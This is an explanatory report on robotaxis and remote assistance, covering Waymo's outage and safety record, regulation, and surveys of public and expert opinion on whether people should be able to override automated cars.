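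Waymo announced shortly after 7 p.m. that it was suspending service, and its cars were back on the roads by Sunday afternoon, Mission Local (2025) reports. In the meantime, it told cars to pull over and brought them back to depots in waves. At a later city hearing, Waymo apologised and said the surge had also delayed answers on its hotline for emergency workers, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. City officials said clearing stranded robotaxis was not their job, and Waymo agreed that it relied too much on emergency workers to do it.

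Waymo responded to the power cut by making its cars less dependent on people. It began an update that tells cars when an area has lost power, so that they can cross junctions where the traffic lights are out more decisively. Waymo had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution in its early days. If the cars could safely have done without many of them, a human safeguard caused part of the traffic jam.

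Tesla cited the episode in a filing to a Californian regulator and stressed that its own remote operators all work in the United States (Thubron, *Tesla says its US-based robotaxi support is better than Waymo's Philippines team*). But the problem was the number of requests, which could have overwhelmed an American office just as easily. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, raised a more serious concern in Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). He argued that regulators should demand proof that robotaxis could cope with an earthquake, which might cut off the phone network as well as the power. Waymo says that a car that loses contact can keep driving until it finds a place to pull over. That may be much harder if hundreds of cars have to do it at once on streets that ambulances need.

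### Dropping into a scene

A driver who looks up from a book has felt the car moving and probably knows what road it is on, but a remote assistant starts without that background. *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators* (Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues, 2021) argues that this creates a distinct out-of-the-loop problem. Camera images give fewer cues to depth than direct sight, sound may be poor or missing, and the assistant cannot feel the car move. The car's sensors can partly compensate by showing things a driver would miss.

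Remote operators understand a vehicle's situation much faster when the vehicle can explain what went wrong. In field trials that Mutzenich and colleagues cite, operators took about 29 seconds when a robotic vehicle reported that its plan had failed, and 162 seconds when it could not identify the problem. The trials covered several kinds of terrain, so the times may not apply to city streets, but the difference is consistent with the Dutch driving assessors' wish to know why their car had asked them to take over.

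Network delay matters less for advice than for remote driving. Waymo reports a typical one-way delay of 150 milliseconds to its American centres and 250 milliseconds to those abroad. At 25 miles per hour, a car travels about 1.7 metres in 150 milliseconds and 2.8 metres in 250. The extra metre could be dangerous if the remote assistant were steering, but it makes little difference to advice for a stationary car. There is no agreed limit for remote driving. Mutzenich and colleagues cite a limit of 50 milliseconds, while Markey's office cites research that found 300 milliseconds could be dangerous.

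Schrank, Walocha and colleagues (2023), in *Human-Centered Design and Evaluation of a Workplace for the Remote Assistance*, tested how quickly people can help from a purpose-built workstation with seven screens. Technical problems spoiled the data of seven of the 41 participants. The other 34 were aged 23 to 31 and had engineering qualifications. Each handled three simulated problems, first with no other task and then while doing a memory task that stood in for other work. In the harder version of the memory task, they compared each number they heard with the one two places earlier.

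| Problem | Assistant's task | Time to accept the request | Time to resolve it | Time to resolve it with the harder memory task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A puddle whose reflections confuse the car | Clear the car to continue | 7.1 s | 33.4 s | 34.0 s |
| A parked vehicle in the lane | Mark a path round it | 7.6 s | 50.8 s | 54.3 s |
| A closed road | Choose another route | 6.4 s | 46.3 s | 54.1 s |

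Participants took about 7 seconds longer with the harder memory task than with an easier version, but not measurably longer than with no memory task. Everyone first did the problems without the memory task, so practice may have hidden part of the slowdown. Schrank and colleagues conclude that participants understood the situations well enough and resolved them quickly, but they did not measure how often an assistant approved something unsafe. The workstation also showed the reason for each request and suggested a type of response, and each participant helped only one car at a time.

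### Germany's technical supervisor

Schrank and colleagues chose engineers because German law requires Level 4 vehicles to have a "technical supervisor" with a degree or a state technician's certificate in a field such as mechanical or automotive engineering. The supervisor becomes involved only when there is evidence that the car needs support, such as a request from the car, and does not watch it continuously.

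German law requires human involvement but does not allow the supervisor's help to be time-critical, so the vehicle must be able to reach a safe state without it. The qualification rule for supervisors is harder to justify. An engineering degree may help someone diagnose a faulty sensor, but deciding whether a car can pass a parked van requires experience of traffic.

The United States has no federal standards for remote assistants. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) said he would introduce a bill to set rules for where they work, what qualifications they need and how much network delay is acceptable. The bill would also require companies to report on remote assistance.

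### The safety record over 271 million miles

Waymo regularly compares its crash rates with those of human drivers. Its latest figures cover 271.3 million miles without a human driver, up to June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
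| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |

The first row represents about three crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. Three is a small number, but even if Waymo's true crash rate were three times as high, it would still be about 84 per cent below the human rate. Waymo's cars had seven crashes that injured pedestrians, compared with an expected 93. The improvement was smaller for front-to-rear collisions between vehicles, with 88 injury crashes compared with an expected 169.

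Waymo counts every crash in which its car made contact with something while in traffic, whoever was at fault. The human figures come from police reports in the same counties, and Waymo weights them toward the areas where its cars drive most. It raises the human rate for "any reported injury" to allow for crashes that people don't report to the police. It makes no such adjustment in the other two rows, which probably understates its advantage there. Waymo has published its methods in peer-reviewed journals and lets anyone download the data, so outsiders can check these results more easily than the simulation it cited after its 2018 test-car crash.

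The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, so it does not show how Waymo compares with a sober, attentive driver. The greater age of human-driven cars explains little of the difference. A study by the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo found 90 per cent fewer injury claims for Waymo than for recent human-driven cars, over 25 million miles. Waymo has not driven far enough for a reliable comparison of deaths alone. The comparison with the human average also leaves out freeways and cannot adjust for the time of day. It does not measure disruption either, so it would miss a robotaxi that blocks an ambulance at a dark junction without crashing.

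### Closed lanes that the cars entered

In June 2026, Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 robotaxis because their software had failed to recognise closed ramps and construction zones on freeways, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. One passenger, Elliot Slade, described a freeway ride in May in which the car sped up as it passed construction signs and police chased it. He and his fiancée could see the danger and thought they were going to die. The car eventually left the freeway and pulled over in a residential area.

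Waymo paused its freeway rides in May and resumed them in July. On 5 November three of its cars drove into a construction zone near Burlingame, and the next day another tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic. Kelety (2026), in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, reports that California's Department of Motor Vehicles responded by banning Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Waymo then suspended freeway rides everywhere but continued its tests with specialists behind the wheel. Waymo says the construction-zone incidents caused no collisions or injuries.

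These failures show a limit of remote assistance. Waymo's assistants wait for a request, and if the software does not recognise that a lane is closed, it may never send one. A Level 3 car can also fail to ask for help, but its driver might look up and notice the cones. A robotaxi passenger may notice them but cannot steer.

### Cars without a steering wheel

American safety standards were written when every car had a driver, and they require manual controls. But manufacturers certify their own vehicles and need no approval before putting them on the road. Tesla began commercial rides in the Cybercab in Austin on 3 September 2026. The next day the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an investigation into how Tesla had decided that the car met the standards (The Standard, *Tesla aims to sell Cybercab robotaxis by end of year*, 2026).

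NHTSA is not opposed to such cars. *Tesla's Driverless Cybercab Was Already Operating In Austin* (Abraham, 2026) reports that the agency has started work on eight rule changes, covering subjects such as brake pedals and mirrors. The existing standards apply until it finishes. It has also given Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, an exemption that explicitly permits remote assistance. Tesla answered NHTSA's questions on 30 October, but the answers are confidential. Two weeks later, Tesla began taking orders from invited private buyers, according to *10 Things You Must Know About Tesla's Cybercab* (International Business Times, 2026). Their cars will work only in areas that Tesla serves, so even an owner will have no way to drive home if the service stops.

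State rules partly determine whether a company can remove the safety monitor from the car. Since May 2026 Texas has required operators of commercial driverless vehicles to get authorisation, and their vehicles must be able to reach a minimal risk condition by themselves. Tesla runs cars there without a human driver, but still puts a safety supervisor in its San Francisco Bay Area cars. California lets Waymo operate without a driver on city streets but not on freeways. Permission can therefore depend on the company and the type of road, and a regulator can withdraw it.

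### Should passengers be able to intervene?

Waymo's record is strong evidence that a robotaxi does not need a passenger who can drive, at least on the city streets where it operates. It is weaker evidence that passengers should be unable to intervene, because it compares Waymo with human drivers and not with robotaxis whose passengers can take over. The record also includes the work of people outside the car, and the same software might have done worse without them. Remote assistants answered requests, and managers paused service when cars entered flooded streets or got stuck in a power cut.

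Even so, the crash rate is now so low that giving passengers a steering wheel would probably do harm. Waymo's cars had about 182 injury crashes in 271.3 million miles. If passengers had taken over once every 10,000 miles and 1 per cent of those takeovers had injured someone, they would have added about 271 injury crashes, more than they could have offset even by preventing all 182. To make the service safer, passengers would need to take over very rarely or be much better at it than this example assumes.

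This calculation does not apply to a button that asks the car to pull over, because the car still does the driving. A nervous passenger who presses it needlessly will usually cause only a delay. But the button relies on the same software that may have missed the danger. If the software has not recognised a construction zone, the car may stop among the workers. The passenger would then be better off with a quick connection to a remote assistant who can see the cones, if one is available.

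## What the public says about overriding the car

Waymo's crash record suggests that giving robotaxi passengers a steering wheel would do more harm than good, but most Americans want some way to take control. In *America meets the self-driving car*, Batur and Pendyala report that three in four of the 8,567 American adults surveyed in February and March 2026 wanted to be able to take over manually if something went wrong. The question did not include any drawback to taking over. In 2017, when researchers asked Americans whether drivers should be able to override a car's safety functions even at a higher risk of collision, slightly fewer than half said yes.

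### Four safety functions and a stated risk

For the 2017 survey, the Open Roboethics Institute, a Canadian think tank on the ethics of robots, and the Korea Transport Institute, a research agency of the South Korean government, questioned 1,252 people in the United States and 500 in South Korea online. The Open Roboethics Institute's *Changing Roles and Responsibilities* presents the results for four situations in which a car acts to prevent a crash.

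In one, the car detects an obstacle ahead and brakes hard, as late as it can while still having room to stop. The driver could override this by pressing the accelerator. In another, the driver starts to turn right without noticing a cyclist in the blind spot, and the car steers back to go straight. The suggested override was to press the brake. In the third, the driver begins a left turn across oncoming traffic and the car brakes because an approaching vehicle is too close, but the driver could continue the turn. In the last, the car moves forward because another vehicle is about to hit it from behind, but the driver could stop the car again.

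Each time, the researchers asked whether the driver should be able to override the function "even if it means there will be a higher risk of collision".

| What the car does | US: yes | US: no | US: don't know | South Korea: yes | South Korea: no | South Korea: don't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brakes for an obstacle ahead | 49% | 30% | 17% | 36% | 25% | 39% |
| Steers away from a cyclist in the blind spot | 44% | 40% | 13% | 36% | 45% | 18% |
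| Prevents a left turn across traffic | 46% | 37% | 14% | 32% | 45% | 23% |
| Moves forward to avoid a rear-end collision | 49% | 32% | 15% | 43% | 38% | 20% |

Another 3 or 4 per cent of Americans gave some other answer. The 17 per cent in the first row is the share left after subtracting the other answers to that question.

American participants who preferred the driver to take over when an accident threatened were the largest group in all four scenarios, but their share never reached 50 per cent. The Open Roboethics Institute nevertheless describes them as a majority. In the cyclist scenario they led by only 4 points, which is within the sampling error.

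The institute also concludes that South Koreans overall thought a human should not intervene, but this fits only two of the four scenarios. In the cyclist and left-turn scenarios, opponents of an override outnumbered supporters, though they were not a majority. Supporters outnumbered opponents by 36 to 25 per cent on emergency braking and by 43 to 38 per cent in the rear-end scenario, although the smaller gap could be chance in a sample of 500.

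Some of the difference between the countries comes from undecided respondents. Among those who took a side on emergency braking, nearly equal shares of Americans (62 per cent) and Koreans (59 per cent) favoured an override. On the left turn, the figures were 55 and 42 per cent, so that disagreement seems real. The Korea Transport Institute translated the questions and ran the Korean survey, and differences in translation or recruitment may have affected the results.

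In both countries, opposition was strongest when the car was correcting a driver's mistake that endangered another road user. People may be less willing to defer to a driver who has just failed to notice a cyclist, but the researchers did not test this explanation, and the scenarios differ in other ways. Braking is an odd example of an override that makes a crash with a cyclist more likely, so some respondents may have ignored the warning about risk. Respondents also weren't told how much the risk would rise, and a person could reasonably accept one extra collision in a million overrides but not one in ten.

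The survey is weaker evidence about self-driving cars than it first appears. The Open Roboethics Institute wanted to study Level 3 and chose these functions because they are familiar building blocks of it. But emergency braking acts only briefly, in a car that a person is driving. Someone who wants that driver to be able to override the system might not want a robotaxi passenger to be able to take over the steering.

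### Wanting the option without wanting to use it

The Open Roboethics Institute treats "yes" answers as a preference for taking over, although the question was whether drivers should be able to do so. *Public Perception and Ethics of Implementing Cars with Automated Features* (2018), a later interview study by the institute, shows why the difference matters. Researchers asked 23 Canadians with driving licences whether, when and why they would want to override automated features.

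Many participants did not want to take over from a feature that was safe, which surprised the researchers. Some doubted that a person could react in time, and others were happy to give up control if it made them and other people safer. Participants still felt that anyone in a car should be able to take control in an emergency, which is compatible with hoping never to need to. They also wanted new drivers to keep learning in cars without automation.

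Handing control back and forth worried them more. They found it hard to know when they could rely on the car, and they expected drivers to get lazy once part of the task was automated. Some would have preferred full automation for this reason. Commuters in the Nottingham simulator looked away from the road more as the week went on, which suggests the worry about laziness was sound.

The interviewers recruited mainly through social media and word of mouth, and 14 of the 23 participants were 35 or younger. The Open Roboethics Institute does not give the number who rejected an override, so readers cannot compare "many" with the survey's percentages.

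The 2017 survey also covered refusing safety-related software updates, a slower way of overruling a manufacturer. One question described an owner who wanted to wait and see whether the updates made cars safer. More than 60 per cent of respondents in each country would let him refuse, at least for a while. Among American respondents, 38 per cent would let him refuse for as long as he liked, while 41 per cent of Korean respondents would let him refuse only for a limited time.

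Another owner refused updates because he was rushing to get to work. In that case, 33 per cent of Americans would allow him to refuse indefinitely, and the share of Koreans who would never allow refusal rose from about a quarter to 37 per cent. Respondents evidently cared about the owner's reason. None of the four override questions gave the driver a reason, so people had to imagine one. They would probably sympathise more with a driver accelerating away from an attacker than with one in a hurry.

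In 2018 the two institutes surveyed 1,374 Americans about sensors that check whether a driver is paying attention. They did not repeat the override questions, but the results bear on what people think drivers should have to do. The Open Roboethics Institute's *Internal Sensors* (2018) reports that 64 per cent would make such sensors compulsory in semi-autonomous cars, compared with 49 per cent for manually driven cars. About two-thirds would make it illegal to fool the sensors, for example by putting a photograph in front of the camera or a clamp on the steering wheel.

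Many Americans would therefore let drivers override the car's brakes, and many would not let them disable the check on their attention, but the two results come from different samples, so they do not show how many people hold both views. The question about compulsory sensors began with a story about a texting driver whose car hit a pedestrian, which probably increased support. But the question about manually driven cars included almost the same story and got less support, although a driver who texts while steering by hand is hardly less dangerous.

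### An operator in the car, at a distance or nowhere

People may also want someone else to be able to intervene. *Comfort with varying levels of human supervision in self-driving cars* (Kaszas and Roberts, 2023) analysed Eurobarometer 92.1, a European Commission survey of 27,565 people across the European Union. Interviewers visited respondents at home in September 2019, explained that fully automated vehicles would not need a human user to intervene, and asked how comfortable they would feel travelling in one under three kinds of supervision.

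| Supervision by a human operator | Totally or fairly comfortable | Not at all comfortable |
|---|---|---|
| In the vehicle | 69.7% | 13.3% |
| Remote | 36.6% | 29.0% |
| None | 21.8% | 48.6% |

Moving the operator out of the vehicle reduced the share of people who felt comfortable by 33 percentage points, and removing the operator altogether reduced it by another 15. People seem to value an operator in the vehicle much more than a remote one. However, each respondent rated all three arrangements, which may have led them to exaggerate the differences.

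The answers do not show how many people want to override the car themselves. Someone who can't drive may want a professional at the controls without wanting to use them. The answers also measure comfort rather than safety. An operator in the vehicle is much like the safety driver in Uber's test car, who did not prevent the crash in Tempe. "Remote supervision" is also ambiguous because it could suggest that someone is watching the car, while Waymo's remote assistants wait for a request from the car. A European who understood this might have rated Waymo's service closer to a car with no supervision.

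The European average hides differences between countries. The Dutch were among the most comfortable with an operator in the car, but among the least comfortable without one. Some people preferred less supervision. People from Romania, Hungary and Poland made up 24 per cent of this group but only 10.8 per cent of the whole sample. Kaszas and Roberts suggest that people in some of these countries may trust one another less, but they did not test this.

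The gap in comfort between men and women also widened as supervision decreased. After adjusting for age, education and other characteristics, Kaszas and Roberts found that men's odds of giving a more comfortable answer were 12 per cent higher than women's with an operator in the car and 73 per cent higher with none. People who had recently heard about automated vehicles were more comfortable than those who had not when a human was supervising, but not measurably so without supervision.

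### Riders want control as much as everyone else

Few Europeans could have ridden in a driverless car in 2019. By early 2026, about 7 per cent of American adults had done so, according to Batur and Pendyala. Nearly 72 per cent of these riders said they would feel comfortable riding alone in a self-driving car, compared with 21 per cent of people who had never ridden in one. But riders were just as likely as everyone else to want manual control if something went wrong.

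Riders chose to try the cars, so they may have trusted them from the start. Even so, if people wanted manual control only because the technology was unfamiliar, those who know and trust it should want that control less. Many riders may see a manual override as a precaution, like a fire extinguisher in a home they consider safe. Unlike an extinguisher, though, an override adds a significant risk, because a needless takeover can cause a crash.

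Having some control may also be reassuring in itself. Kaszas and Roberts cite a 2018 study by Dietvorst and colleagues, which was not about driving, in which people preferred algorithms whose decisions they could influence. Discussing a consumer survey, Greg Brannon, an engineering director at the American motoring organisation AAA, told METRO Magazine that people are much more likely to embrace self-driving cars if they can take back control. A manufacturer could therefore have a commercial reason to install an override even if it made the car slightly less safe.

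People mention an override much less often when nobody suggests it to them. In *Older Adult Willingness to Use Fully Autonomous Vehicle (FAV) Ride Sharing* (2021), Siegfried, Bayne and colleagues asked 124 Americans aged 65 or over what features or services would make them willing to use a driverless ride service. Only four named the ability to override the automation, while 31 wanted a proven safety record. One of the four added that a car engineered well enough would not need an override, because it would detect dangers long before the passenger did.

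The count of four probably understates how many people wanted control. Some people who rejected the service said they would want more control at traffic lights, on turns or in bad weather, and 13 discussed wanting a driver. The researchers also used a convenience sample, and most participants were unwilling to ride at all. But the contrast with the 2026 survey suggests that many people who agree they want manual control may not consider it especially important.

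### How the question shapes the answer

The surveys most directly about control give very different impressions of what the public wants. MacRumors' *Public Skeptical of Self-Driving Cars Despite Race to Perfect Technology* (2016) describes an older poll in the table, by the American car-valuation company Kelley Blue Book.

| Survey | What people considered | Cost mentioned | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
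| Kelley Blue Book, 2016 (MacRumors) | Keeping full control of their vehicle | Less safe roads | Just over half preferred it |
| Two institutes, 2017, US sample (Open Roboethics Institute) | A driver overriding a safety function | Higher risk of collision | 44 to 49% would allow it |
| Older adults, 2019 (Siegfried and colleagues) | Any feature that would make them willing to ride | None | 4 of 124 named an override |
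| US adults, 2026 (Batur and Pendyala) | Taking manual control if something goes wrong | None | About 75% wanted it |

Americans split roughly in half in both surveys that mentioned a danger, but three-quarters wanted control in the 2026 survey, which did not mention one. Mentioning the danger probably explains part of this gap, but it can't be the only explanation because the surveys also differed in date, sample and type of vehicle. The phrase "if something goes wrong" also matters because it implies that the car has already failed, whereas the 2017 questions described a car that had correctly detected a danger. A person could consistently want to overrule the car that failed but not the one that correctly detected a danger.

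A fair test would ask two random halves of a sample the same question and mention the risk to only one half. Tennant, Stares and Howard (2019), in *Public discomfort at the prospect of autonomous vehicles*, used this method to study question order in a survey of 11,827 drivers in 11 European countries. They asked half of their British and German respondents about courtesy towards other drivers before introducing automated cars, and the other half afterwards. The order made no measurable difference to people's views of the cars. In a separate experiment, changing the order of four imagined traffic situations slightly changed how people said they would behave.

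Completing the questionnaire changed some people's answers. When Tennant and colleagues asked again at the end how comfortable people would feel using an automated car, 26 per cent of those with an opinion were more comfortable than before and 13 per cent were less comfortable. Many people have not settled their views on a product they have never used, so small differences between polls deserve little weight.

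Public opinion also depends on what the car is called. In a poll by PAVE, an American group that educates the public about automated vehicles, people responded more favourably to "self-driving car" (a score of 3) than to "driverless car" (−13), although both terms can describe the same vehicle. A vehicle with safety systems and a human driver "always in full control" scored 49, but that description is closer to ordinary driver assistance, so the higher score partly reflects a different product.

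Asking whether people should be able to override the car can mean very different things at different levels of automation. At Level 2, the driver must correct the car's mistakes, so the question is almost the same as whether drivers should be able to do their job. In a Level 4 robotaxi, the question is whether a passenger with no driving duties should be able to interrupt a working system.

Support for allowing people to take control also does not imply support for requiring them to stay ready to do so. Three-quarters of Americans want to be able to take control, but few of them may want to watch the road throughout a ride in case they need to. The sensor survey came closer to measuring support for such a duty. It was intended to be about Level 3, but it described a driver who should have been watching the road, which is the driver's role at Level 2. Support for attention sensors in that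 car therefore does not show that people want Level 3 users or robotaxi passengers to keep watch.

These surveys also concentrate on emergencies, while many real overrides are routine. The Dutch driving assessors and Japanese researchers described earlier often took over because the car was slow or hesitant. A driver has more time when taking over to close a large gap in traffic than to avoid a pedestrian, but closing the gap has less to do with safety. Someone who wants manual control for emergencies might not think impatient drivers should have it.

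### Is it irrational to want a riskier option?

Respondents who want an override "even if" it makes a collision more likely may not believe that the car will be right. They may be thinking of cases where the driver knows that the obstacle is a plastic bag, or that moving forward to avoid a rear-end collision would send the car into a pedestrian. For these respondents, a "yes" is a judgement about safety, even though the researchers had told them to assume a higher risk. The survey cannot separate them from people who accept the risk and want control anyway.

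People who accept the risk of overriding the car can appeal to personal autonomy. Adults may ride motorcycles or climb mountains because they value something more than being as safe as possible, and they can value controlling their own car in the same way. Tennant and colleagues found that people who enjoyed driving had less favourable views of automated cars in all 11 countries, so for some people, giving up control is a loss in itself. On this view, a driver who understands the danger and still wants an override simply has different priorities from a safety engineer.

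A climber mostly risks their own life, but a driver also puts other people at risk. Suppose a driver values having an override at £10 a month, and using it adds expected harm worth £6 a month to the driver and £8 to everyone else. The driver is rational to want the override, because £10 is more than £6. But the total harm is £14, so the override leaves people as a group £4 a month worse off, and those who bear the £8 have not agreed to it. Other road users, such as a cyclist in the driver's blind spot, also have a claim to autonomy, which includes not being endangered for the sake of someone else's sense of control.

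Defenders of the override can answer that society already lets people drive by hand, which endangers others every day. Drivers accept this risk from one another in return for the freedom to drive. This argument is fairly good for drivers but weaker for pedestrians and cyclists, who bear much more risk from cars than they impose on drivers. It also weakens as automation improves, because people can then get around without the risk of manual driving. Kaszas and Roberts cite researchers who propose banning manual driving once full automation is reliable enough.

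The autonomy argument is stronger for choosing a destination or ending a frightening ride than for steering in an emergency. The first two matter a great deal to the passenger and usually add little risk for anyone else. Steering in an emergency can add a lot of risk, and the passenger may gain little from it beyond the feeling of being in charge. Few people think bus passengers' autonomy is violated because they can't steer, but most would object if passengers couldn't get off.

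A button that makes a robotaxi pull over would satisfy much of this claim without requiring the passenger to drive, but it might not satisfy people who doubt the car's software. Batur and Pendyala did not ask whether the people who wanted manual control would accept such a button instead.

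## A survey that asked experts whether humans should intervene

Few people who answer public surveys about self-driving cars have ridden in one. Specialists know more about the cars, or about the people who would have to take over, so they may have better grounds for their views. *Driverless Futures?* (Tennant, Stares and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 80 people it loosely called experts. Those who develop the technology were more sceptical than the others about humans taking over from it. But the survey is small, and its "non-technical experts" include many people whose only stated connection with the field is an interest in it.

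### Who counted as an expert

Tennant and Stares also worked on the survey of drivers in 11 European countries described earlier. For the expert survey, their team emailed people involved in self-driving vehicles and posted an invitation in two Reddit groups. In December 2021 and January 2022, 113 people started the questionnaire and 80 finished its short first part. Of these 80, 48 had received a direct invitation and 32 came from Reddit. The statements about intervention were in an optional second part, and 73 people answered all the questions on self-driving vehicles.

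Almost 90 per cent of the 80 experts were men. Nearly half had spent most of their lives in North America, and most of the others in Britain or continental Europe. They reported their own roles and could choose more than one.

| Role | People who chose it | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Developing the technology in a company | 29 | Technical |
| Researching the technology outside a company | 11 | Technical |
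| Researching its social side | 16 | Non-technical, unless also in a technical role |
| Working on regulation, standards or policy | 21 | Non-technical, unless also in a technical role |
| Interested observer | 35 | Non-technical, unless also in a technical role |
| Other | 13 | Non-technical, unless also in a technical role |

This gave 37 technical experts and 43 non-technical ones. A lawyer who also helped to develop the vehicles would count as technical. Tennant and colleagues report that 26 per cent of the sample, or about 21 people, were interested observers with no role in the field. They must all be in the non-technical group, so they make up about half of it, and an enthusiast from Reddit counts as much as a psychologist who studies takeovers.

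### Four statements about control

The researchers defined self-driving vehicles (SDVs) as vehicles designed to drive themselves on some or all ordinary roads without needing a human operator. People with a driving licence then rated four statements on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree".

One statement was "SDVs should always drive themselves without needing or allowing intervention from a human driver". Another was that the respondent, as a rider, would want to be able to take over "if I felt I could handle the situation more safely". A third was a worry that riders "would not be able to react quickly enough" if the moving vehicle prompted them to take control. The remaining statement was that the respondent would be willing to let the vehicle drive to make better use of the time.

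Most technical experts doubted that they would want to take over, while the non-technical experts' answers were closer to the public's. Overall, the experts were more willing than the public to let the car drive, and more worried about handing control back to a human while the car was moving.

The technical experts' scepticism is notable because the question's wording favours intervention. Respondents could assume that taking over would be safer, or at least feel safer, whereas those in the US and Korean survey had to accept a higher risk of collision to have an override. An engineer who still did not want the option may have doubted that a rider's feeling was a good guide to safety.

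The researchers invited comments after these statements, giving "It depends!" as an example, but their report quotes none of the experts' comments. The researchers suggest that the technical experts may have been thinking of research on the dangers of Level 3.

### The public wants control and doubts people can use it

Tennant, Stares and colleagues (2022) put the same statements to 4,860 British adults in late 2021 and published the results in a companion report, also called *Driverless Futures?* Among drivers, 81 per cent wanted to be able to take over. Non-drivers rated a different statement, and 79 per cent agreed with having a human driver on board who could take control if necessary. Only 912 people, about 19 per cent, thought the vehicles should always drive themselves without human intervention.

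About 80 per cent wanted someone to be able to take over, but 69 per cent worried that riders would react too slowly, so at least about 49 per cent held both views. One respondent dreaded "being in a car and having no control over it".

The two views conflict less than they seem to. The rider chooses when to take over in the first statement, while the car chooses in the statement about slow reactions. The first statement also refers to "I" and the second to "SDV riders", and people who overrate their own driving may expect only others to react slowly.

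The team also ran the survey with 1,890 people in the United States and found broadly similar attitudes. In *Public anticipations of self-driving vehicles in the UK and US*, Tennant, Stilgoe and colleagues (2025) later analysed what respondents in both countries wrote about the vehicles in their own words. People raised safety more often as a concern than as a hope.

### Is the difference between experts real?

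Tennant and colleagues looked more closely at statements on which technical and non-technical experts' average scores differed by roughly half a point or more. They comment on the difference between the two groups on taking control, so it was probably at least that large.

Suppose the answers within each group had a standard deviation of 1.2 points, a plausible figure when opinion is divided on a five-point scale. With groups of 37 and 43, the standard error of the difference between their averages would be

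1.2 × √(1/37 + 1/43) ≈ 0.27 points.

A difference must be about twice the standard error, or 0.53 points, to be unlikely to result from chance, so the survey could barely detect a difference of half a point. For percentages near 50, the threshold is about 22 percentage points. Both thresholds are optimistic because some people dropped out before the end and the respondents were not a random sample of experts.

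Numbers are available for two other statements on which the groups differed.

| People who agreed that: | Technical experts | Non-technical experts | UK public | US public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After a collision, occupants should have the same duties as drivers | 18% | About 40% | 71% | 65% |
| Self-driving vehicles will give easy access to transport to people who lack it | 77% | 53% | 43% | 50% |

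The 40 per cent figure is an estimate based on the 30 per cent total for all experts. Both gaps are only slightly larger than chance could produce, and because the survey had 39 statements on self-driving vehicles, chance alone would produce about two gaps of that size. However, in the table and on taking control, the non-technical experts fall between the technical experts and the public, or close to the public. This pattern is some evidence of a real difference.

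The experts also split over whether self-driving vehicles must be recognisable as such, but the figures for this split are harder to trust. The UK report states that 61 per cent of all experts and 77 per cent of technical experts rejected this requirement, while the expert report states that 46 per cent of all experts accepted it. The two figures for all experts cannot both be right, because they add up to 107 per cent.

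On most subjects, Tennant and colleagues found little difference between technical and non-technical experts. They think experts disagree mainly because the technology is at an early stage. The split over taking control is one of the exceptions, but this finding is tentative and needs to be tested in a larger study.

### A steering wheel in a fully automated car

In a larger survey, transport professionals were almost evenly divided over which kind of car they would support if Level 5 (fully automated) vehicles were inevitable. For *Safety of autonomous vehicles*, Rezaei and Caulfield (2021) recruited respondents through transport groups on LinkedIn in 2019 and analysed 185 complete responses, 77 from academics and 108 from the private sector.

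Ninety-six people, or 51.9 per cent, chose a car with a steering wheel and some manual controls. Another 83, or 44.9 per cent, chose one without a steering wheel, and six wanted neither. The difference of 13 people is small enough that it could be due to chance.

Of the 85 respondents who considered safety the most significant concern about these vehicles, 61 per cent wanted a steering wheel, compared with 44 per cent of the other 100. A third of those 85 still preferred no steering wheel. Rezaei and Caulfield suggest that some professionals may see the wheel itself as a hazard, because a driver who has stopped paying attention might fail to take over properly.

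The survey cannot show whether engineers differ from other specialists, because Rezaei and Caulfield did not report the steering-wheel answers by field. They kept only people with expertise in transport, in fields from engineering and modelling to policy and psychology. They also removed 13 responses from authorities, which might have shown how public officials view the question. They acknowledge that not all respondents were experts in automated vehicles.

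### What a handover has to include

Experts and non-experts agree more about cars that hand control back to the driver. Rodak, Jamson and colleagues (2020), in *User requirements for autonomous vehicles*, compared what 85 experts and 50 non-experts considered necessary for a handover. The work was part of Trustonomy, a European research project on trust in automated vehicles.

The researchers sorted 25 requirements into things a system must, should, could or would ideally do. The non-experts scored each requirement from 1 to 5, and their most common score determined its priority.

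| Requirement | Experts' priority | Non-experts' priority | Non-experts giving the top score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The driver can regain control at any time | Must | Must | 37 of 50 |
| The driver takes over within the time allowed in 99.7% of cases | Must | Must | 39 of 50 |
| The car checks for alcohol or drugs before handing back control | Should | Must | 35 of 50 |
| The driver can easily understand and use the display and controls | Should | Must | 39 of 50 |
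| The project assesses how well the driver intervenes | Must | Could | 8 of 50 |

Both groups considered it essential that drivers be able to take control at any time, and none of the 50 non-experts scored this below 3. But they cared much less about measuring how well drivers use that control. This is a weak point in the popular case for an override, because an override's value depends on how the driver uses it. The demand for punctual takeovers is also less strict than it sounds, because in a fleet with a million takeovers a day, a success rate of 99.7 per cent would still leave 3,000 late ones.

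Rodak and colleagues report that the two groups agreed on 13 requirements, although their table shows 12. Either count is about half of the requirements. The comparison is rough because the "experts" included ordinary car drivers as well as driver trainers, risk analysts, industry staff and people working on certification or law. The "non-experts" were attending a transport congress in Warsaw, and some may have been transport students or researchers. The experts also prioritised the requirements by a different method, so some disagreements may come from the scoring.

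Each expert ranked 32 statements, and the researchers used factor analysis, a statistical method, to identify three groups who had ranked them alike. "Suspicious controllers" worried about drivers who were asleep, drunk or out of their seats, while the "cognitively concerned" worried about distraction. Both groups wanted drivers to be able to take control at any time. "Information seekers" cared more about clear messages from the car and a chance to practise, and saw less need to monitor the driver. Rodak and colleagues do not say which professions the experts in each group came from.

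### Specialists who blame misuse

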